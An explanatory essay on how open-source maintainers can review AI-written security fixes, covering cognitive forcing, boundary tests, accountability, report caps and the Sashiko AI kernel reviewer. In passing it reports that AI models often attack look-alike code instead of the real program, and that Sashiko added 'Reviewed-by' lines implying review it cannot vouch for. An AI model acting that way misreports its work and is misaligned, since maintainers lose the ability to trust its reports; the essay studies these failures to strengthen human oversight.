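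Defenders of human review can accept that some flaws need a fix within hours. They mostly dispute the value of h, because AI-written fixes often pass the available tests and are still wrong. They also expect d to be higher for maintainers than for strangers in an experiment, and H to be higher if many projects share a mistake. In an article described by Zorz, six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery allow that AI-written code may improve, but say a human still has to assess the extra code.

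Estimates of h differ widely enough to change when review is worthwhile. OpenAI had to withdraw about 0.5% of the fixes from its Defense Factory, while about 20% of the fixes in 1Password's study removed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaved. With a careful reviewer, review is worthwhile until the chance of an attack during the delay reaches 0.25% if h is 0.5%, or 11% if h is 20%. But OpenAI's reviewers had already filtered the fixes behind the lower figure, so it is not good evidence for skipping review.

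For most flaws, the evidence on exploitation supports reading the fix before release, provided that the work stays private and the fix doesn't wait weeks for review. The case for installing a fix before reading it is much stronger when attacks have begun or the fix is already public, especially if the program can be reached from the internet. Better AI models may make these situations more common by making flaws and fixes harder to keep secret. That would leave maintainers less time for review without making the fixes any more likely to be right.

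## Practices that keep human review effective

When maintainers have little time for each fix, it helps a good deal to understand the flaw before opening an AI-written patch. They can then check whether the patch fixes the flaw, whereas maintainers who start with the patch tend to check only whether it makes sense.

### Before opening the fix

A reviewer should start by running the proof of concept on the current program, to avoid merging a patch for a flaw that doesn't exist. Mozilla runs this check automatically before an engineer sees a report. The proof of concept has to attack the program itself. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other server software, warns that AI models often write code similar to the project's and attack that instead. The similar code is easier to attack, and CNCF treats the substitution as a hint that the real program may be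 safe.

Trying to reproduce a reported flaw can be useful even when the attempt fails. In a 2026 email thread about the Linux file system ext4, *ext4: prevent deadlock from duplicate EA inode references on corrupted fs*, a developer ran a colleague's proof of concept for a flaw that an AI reviewer had reported. The developer could not reproduce the flaw but found an older bug and fixed it with a new patch.

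Running a proof of concept may take two minutes for a flaw triggered by an overlong name, or days for one that depends on exact timing or unusual hardware. In the harder cases, a failed attempt is weak evidence that the flaw doesn't exist.

Next, still without opening the fix, the reviewer writes down the cause in a sentence or two. For the invented server's `save_name` function, the reviewer might write, "The name field holds 16 bytes, and nothing compares `len` with 16." Writing this requires looking up the size of the field, and a reviewer who has just written "16" is much more likely to notice that the proposed fix uses 32.

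The best evidence for committing to an answer before seeing the AI's comes from an experiment about food. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals, and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

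Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation and sometimes its stated confidence. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which the researchers call cognitive forcing. These participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

| How participants got the AI suggestion | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
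|---|---|---|
| No AI suggestion | 49% | – |
| Immediately, with an explanation | 8% | 64% |
| After answering, after a wait, or on request | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but participants without any AI help still did much better. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than waiting briefly for it.

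Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Forcing therefore seems to have reduced accuracy when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67% based on these averages. This is probably a good trade in security, where a bad patch can do so much harm.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave worse ratings to the designs that best reduced over-reliance, but the evidence for this is mainly a correlation: people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, participants averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Working without AI had the lowest average, 3.13.

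Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others, at least on the full task of choosing both ingredients. Maintainers may well enjoy such work more than the average person recruited online, but a tired volunteer with forty reports may not. If writing down the cause is optional, busy reviewers will probably skip it. A project could instead ask reporters to send the proof of concept, the explanation and the patch as separate files, and require reviewers to fill in a box for the cause before they open the explanation or the patch.

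### Tests that wrong fixes fail

A test for a security fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. A test that passes on both does not detect the flaw. For example, storing a five-letter name works before and after any of the fixes to `save_name`, so adding more tests like that would not show whether the overflow was fixed.

The reviewer also needs to test inputs close to the limit, because a test using the 40-byte proof of concept fails before and passes after each of the three wrong fixes. For this function, two more tests are enough. The program should accept a 16-byte name and refuse a 17-byte one. Each wrong fix fails one of these tests.

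To choose these inputs, the reviewer must first find out that the field holds 16 bytes. The AI system that wrote the fix should therefore not write all the tests. If it mistakenly wrote the fix for a 32-byte field, it will probably test names of 32 and 33 bytes, and the wrong fix may pass both.

The studies of AI-written fixes support this practice, since stricter tests rejected between a third and two fifths of the fixes that had passed easier tests. But writing a test can take longer than writing the fix, and some flaws are very hard to test automatically. A published test also gives attackers a working example, so a project may want to keep it private until most users have updated.

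The reviewer then searches for the same mistake elsewhere, to prevent an omission error. In the server, this means checking every other place where the program copies a sender's data into a record. The Mozilla engineer who replaced a correct but narrow AI draft with a broader change did this from memory. An AI system can help by listing similar lines, but a person still has to decide which matter.

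A search often finds old problems unrelated to the report, and these can delay an urgent fix. In an exchange quoted by Chen (2026), Theodore Tso, who maintains ext4, suggested that a contributor who learns of an older bug can fix it in a later patch or leave a note in the code, without holding up the current patch.

### Someone who answers for the change

Before merging a fix, a reviewer should ask a person to explain it and take responsibility if it goes wrong. For `save_name`, a good question is "What happens when the server displays a 16-byte name?" A contributor who understands the change can answer from the code. Follow-up questions help reveal whether someone is only passing on an AI system's answers.

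There is some experimental evidence that accountability reduces errors in work with automated aids. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to answer for their performance with an automated aid. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Wilkins cites the study, in a thesis on accountability in work with automated systems, as evidence that accountability improves performance.

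Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

Feeling accountable may make people more careful, but careful people may also be more likely to say they feel accountable. Experienced pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter's instruction adds little. The same may be true of someone who has maintained a library for ten years, while a newcomer submitting a first AI-written fix may respond more like the participants in the 2000 study.

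What people are accountable for also matters. A project that publishes only how quickly its maintainers close reports makes them accountable for speed. Asking for explanations takes time and can put off good contributors who are shy or write poor English. A short answer in plain words should be enough.

An experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests that a security checklist adds little beyond a simple reminder to look for security problems. Older support for checklists comes from formal inspections, which the engineer Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. Kamalı and colleagues describe reports that these inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing.

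Fagan's method also included trained moderators, time to prepare and a check on every correction, so the checklist may not explain much of its success. A later study by Lawrence Votta found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone, before the inspection meeting. A small project could therefore skip the meeting and use a one-line reminder: "Look for security problems other than the one in the report." The reminder takes a few seconds to read and may make reviewers less likely to stop at the reported flaw.

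### Fewer reports and more time

Reviewers can't follow many of these practices if the queue keeps growing. Suppose two maintainers have ten hours a week between them and need 90 minutes for each report. They can finish six or seven reports a week. With 13 reports open, a new one waits about two weeks, and with 40 open, it waits about six.

A cap on open reports keeps the wait short and removes some of the pressure on reviewers to skim. But it doesn't reduce the number of flaws, and someone with a serious report may find the queue full. A project with a cap therefore needs an exception for flaws that attackers are already using. It could also limit each reporter to two or three open reports, so that one person with a scanner can't fill the queue. No experiment seems to have tested whether such caps lead to better reviews.

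Filtering reports before they reach a maintainer saves everyone time. CNCF recommends that each project publish a threat model, a document describing which attacks the program should resist and which problems don't count as vulnerabilities. For example, if a program can run only with full administrator rights, its ability to do what an administrator can do is not a vulnerability. People who run scanners should give the scanner this document and then check every finding themselves. The three false positives that Mythos reported in curl concerned documented shortcomings, so such a filter might have removed them.

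CNCF also suggests that maintainers ask an AI system which part of the threat model a report concerns, if any. This is quick, but if the AI system wrongly discards a report of a real flaw, nobody may ever look at it. Maintainers could read one in every 20 discarded reports to check whether any describe real flaws.

Labels for AI-written fixes take almost no effort to add, but Khojah and colleagues found no clear sign in their eye-tracking experiment that labels make people read more thoroughly. A label such as the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" line is more useful later, for finding other fixes made with the same tool. The line includes the model's version, and Tso (2026) agreed with another developer that an AI system's reviews are hard to judge without knowing which model wrote them.

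Paying reviewers gives them more time for the other practices. CNCF asks companies to lend expert employees to open-source projects and to pay for triage services and the computing that AI tools need. It advises maintainers who want help from their employers to compare this year's reports and triage times with last year's.

Payment doesn't guarantee careful work. Buçinca and colleagues offered a $3 bonus to the top performer in each group they recruited, more than the $2.50 each participant earned, but many still followed wrong AI suggestions. Paying reviewers for each merged fix could make review worse by rewarding quick approval, so paying by the hour seems safer.

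### Current guidance compared

CNCF has the most detailed advice on what should happen before a maintainer sees a report. It asks reporters to test a working proof of concept, review everything an AI system has written, and take personal responsibility for the report. Reports without a proof of concept get low priority. CNCF's advice on fixes is briefer. Developers can use AI to write fixes and tests, but they should review the results carefully and are accountable for what they submit. CNCF doesn't mention a second reviewer or a test that fails on the old code.

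CNCF wants a clear explanation, a proof of concept and a severity rating before maintainers start on a fix. This order would help them think about the cause first. But CNCF also asks reporters to supply an example fix, so maintainers may see one before they have considered the cause. CNCF expects maintainers to get better fixes from an AI model than reporters do, because maintainers know the code and can direct the model.

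The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) sets general standards for tests and second reviewers through its Best Practices badge, which has three levels. For the middle level, a project must add tests for at least half of the bugs it fixed in the past six months. For the highest, someone other than the author must review at least half of all changes before release. Neither rule is specific to AI reports, and a project could meet the review rule without a second person reviewing any of its security fixes.

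OpenSSF's Scorecard is a program that automatically rates projects' security practices. Its guidance doesn't count AI reviews as code review, because they don't ensure that a second person understands the change. However, Scorecard relies on signs such as a recorded approval or a merge by someone other than the author, so it can give full credit for fixes that no reviewer has read.

GitHub can enforce some of these rules. A project can block a merge until the tests pass and a second person approves, and can require a new approval if someone changes the code after the review. When GitHub introduced reviews by its AI assistant Copilot, they appeared only as comments, so they didn't count as the required approval. GitHub also requires a working proof of concept in reports of flaws in its own products.

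A small project could combine CNCF's rules for incoming reports, OpenSSF's rules for tests, and the GitHub settings that stop anyone from merging alone by accident, although none of these ensures that the second person reads the fix.

### Sashiko as a second reviewer

Sashiko is an AI tool that reviews patches sent to the Linux kernel's mailing lists. Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the project. Gushchin (2026) announced it in March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* and reported that it had found 53% of the bugs in a set of 1,000. A couple of months earlier, the figure had been in the low thirties.

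Roman Gushchin built the set from recent patches with a "Fixes:" line, which names the earlier change that introduced a bug. Human reviewers had missed every bug in the set, since each one needed a later fix. So the 53% that Sashiko found were all bugs that people had missed. If human reviewers catch 60 bugs out of 100 and Sashiko finds 53% of the other 40, together they catch about 81.

That would be very useful, but it doesn't show that Sashiko is better than human reviewers. People had missed every bug in this set, so their score was bound to be zero, and Sashiko would also score zero on a set of bugs that it had missed and people had caught. The set also covers bugs in general, not only security flaws, and Gushchin doesn't explain how he decided that a comment by Sashiko matched a known bug. However, he points out that some of these bugs can't be found by reading the code, so even a perfect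 reviewer would score below 100%.

#### False alarms

The 53% also excludes false alarms, which Gushchin considers much harder to measure. Sashiko's documentation puts them within about 20%, based on limited manual checks, and describes most of them as unclear cases. Maintainers' estimates differ widely. In *Stop false review statements*, an email thread he started in May 2026, Krzysztof Kozlowski (2026) put false positives at roughly 80–90%. Roeck (2026) replied that in his experience, 80–90% of the findings were true.

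A maintainer who needs 20 minutes to check each finding will take over two hours on average to find one real problem if 85% of findings are false, but about 24 minutes if 85% are true. Both men may be right about their own parts of the kernel. They may also count differently, since a comment can be accurate but too trivial to act on. Krummrich (2026), another maintainer, found Sashiko's comments on C code decent but those on Rust code not quite as good.

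Some correct review comments concern bugs that the patch didn't introduce. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) sorted 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches by looking for typical phrases. About 72% concerned the patch itself, 12% its effects on existing code, and 9% older problems. Older problems came up in 19% of the reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average. The analysis didn't examine whether the findings were correct.

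Developers who reduce false alarms may also lose real findings. Gushchin thought an earlier set of instructions, which strongly discouraged false positives, had caused the AI system to miss real problems. He considered sending all comments to a patch's author but only the serious ones to maintainers. *Learning From Developers* (2026) describes another approach, FLINT, which applies rules based on ten years of reviews of the kernel's memory code. FLINT had a false-positive rate 1.6 times lower and found two problems in a recent version of Linux.

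According to Tso, the ext4 developers first had Sashiko's reviews sent only to the patch's author and the maintainer, so that mistakes would bother few people. Once satisfied with the results, they had the reviews sent to the whole mailing list. Tso reports that Sashiko found problems that people who knew the code very well had missed, but that its suggested solutions were weaker. Maintainers therefore have reason to take its warnings seriously but trust its fixes less.

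#### When the tool finds nothing

A lack of comments from Sashiko can also mislead people. Sashiko had begun to add a "Reviewed-by" line to some patches, apparently when it found no problems. In the kernel, this line is a reviewer's personal statement that a patch is fit to merge, and Kozlowski objected that a program can't make such a statement. Pinchart (2026) said that maintainers treat some people's "Reviewed-by" lines as a sign that they needn't look at the patch. If a maintainer treated Sashiko's line the same way, they could merge a bug it missed without reading the patch.

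Gushchin paused the lines until the developers could agree on what to do. Corbet (2026), who wrote the kernel's definition of "Reviewed-by", said he had been thinking of human reviewers and suggested "Scanned-by" for tools. "Scanned-by" seems a better label, partly because Sashiko can give different results for the same patch on different runs.

An AI review may also miss questions that have little to do with bugs. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch for a flaw that could expose old data in a large block of memory. Two functions could clear the memory correctly. One is generally faster, while the other lets the computer switch to other tasks more often, and the better choice depends on the kernel's configuration.

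Zhou and colleagues used AI systems to classify review discussions, and estimate that about 60% of kernel reviews involve at least one such choice. They then tested AI systems on 79 such choices from real reviews. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system finds most of the choices and raises few irrelevant ones. Their own system scored 0.259, and Sashiko, the best existing system they tried, scored 0.213.

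#### Shared blind spots

Gushchin's figure measures how often an AI reviewer notices mistakes that people missed, not mistakes in AI-written fixes. When an AI system writes a bad fix, it has failed to notice its own mistake, and a similar model reviewing the fix may misread the same line for the same reason.

Suppose 40 out of 100 AI-written fixes are bad. A reviewer that catches 53% of the bad fixes would miss about 19. If the reviewer could never notice half of the author's mistakes and caught 53% of the rest, it would miss about 29. These numbers are invented, but the risk of shared mistakes is real. In 1Password's study, models from rival companies often made the same weak repair.

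Researchers could collect bad fixes from one model and have the same model, a rival model and people review them, to measure how often each one misses the errors. Until someone does this, a project should at least review fixes with a model from a different company than the one whose model wrote them. The human reviewer should also read the AI comments last, so that the comments don't determine which lines get attention.

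### Finding out whether review works

Airports test the screeners who look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or a knife to the image of a real bag. The screener then learns whether they caught it, and the airport learns how often its screeners miss one.

The false images may also help by making weapons appear more often. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reviewers who almost never see a bad fix may similarly become less observant.

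A software project can test its reviewers with practice reviews. One maintainer takes a correct fix, makes it wrong, for example by changing `len > 16` to `len > 32`, and puts it among several real fixes in a private copy of the project. The other maintainers have agreed to such tests but don't know which fix is wrong. The project can also use old fixes that later needed correcting, since these contain mistakes that reviewers missed. A reviewer who remembers the case should skip it.

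Consent matters when reviewers are tested with deliberately faulty patches. In 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the University of Minnesota from contributing to the Linux kernel after its researchers sent such patches to maintainers who had not agreed to take part.

Small tests give only rough results. If reviewers catch six of ten planted mistakes, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. If they catch 24 of 40, the range narrows to about 43% to 75%. A small project might need a year or more to test reviewers with 40 planted mistakes, but even ten would show whether reviewers were catching almost nothing.

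The share of AI-written fixes that reviewers change or reject is relatively easy to collect. If about a third of a tool's fixes are bad and reviewers change or reject only 2% of all its fixes, they are catching at most about 6% of the bad ones. But a low share can be fine if someone has already filtered out most of the bad fixes.

A project can estimate how many bad fixes pass review by combining the share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch with the share of real fixes they reject. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted mistakes and reject 12 out of 100 real fixes, all for good reasons. Then about 20 of the 100 were probably bad, and eight of those got through. This estimate assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, which may be too optimistic.

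CNCF's suggested measures include the number of reports, how many are valid, how serious they are and how long triage takes. These are useful for showing that a project needs help, but they don't measure whether anyone reads the fixes.

### One flaw, two maintainers

Suppose Ana and Ben maintain the invented server. An AI system reports a flaw in `save_name`, provides a 40-byte name as a proof of concept, and proposes the fix `if (len > 32) return -1;`. The times below are guesses for a simple flaw.

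| Step | Who | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the proof of concept on the current code | Ana | 10 |
| Look up the record and write down the cause | Ana | 10 |
| Write tests with 16-byte and 17-byte names, and run them on the old code | Ana | 15 |
| Open the proposed fix, test it and correct it | Ana | 10 |
| Search for the same mistake elsewhere | Ana | 15 |
| Read the change and the record, run the tests and question Ana | Ben | 20 |
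| Read an AI review of the change | Ben | 5 |
| Label the AI system's part, name the person responsible and merge | Ben | 5 |

Ana noted that the field holds 16 bytes, so the 32 in the proposed fix looks wrong to her as soon as she opens it. Her test confirms this, because the fix accepts the 17-byte name. She changes the number to 16 and runs both tests again. While searching, she finds a function that copies a user's city into a 24-byte field without checking the length, and she fixes it separately.

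Skitka also studied whether working in pairs reduces automation bias, and found that pairs missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions about as often as people working alone. A second person who relies on the same machine may therefore add little. Ben has deliberately not read the AI report and starts from the code, so he has a chance to notice something that both the report and Ana overlooked. He asks Ana what happens when the server displays a 16-byte name, and she explains that it sends exactly 16 bytes because it uses the recorded length.

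The whole process takes 90 minutes. If reviewers have less time, the AI review should be the first step they skip, since checking its false alarms could take much longer than reading it. If they still need to save time, they can postpone the search for similar mistakes until the next day, but they shouldn't abandon it, because attackers who see the published fix may search for those mistakes too.

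If attackers are already using the flaw, Ben can do his review after the release. The last steps to drop when time is short are looking up the record and testing the 16-byte and 17-byte names. The 17-byte test also shows that the flaw is real, so Ana can skip the original proof of concept if she has to. With only 15 minutes, she could still find out that the proposed fix was wrong.
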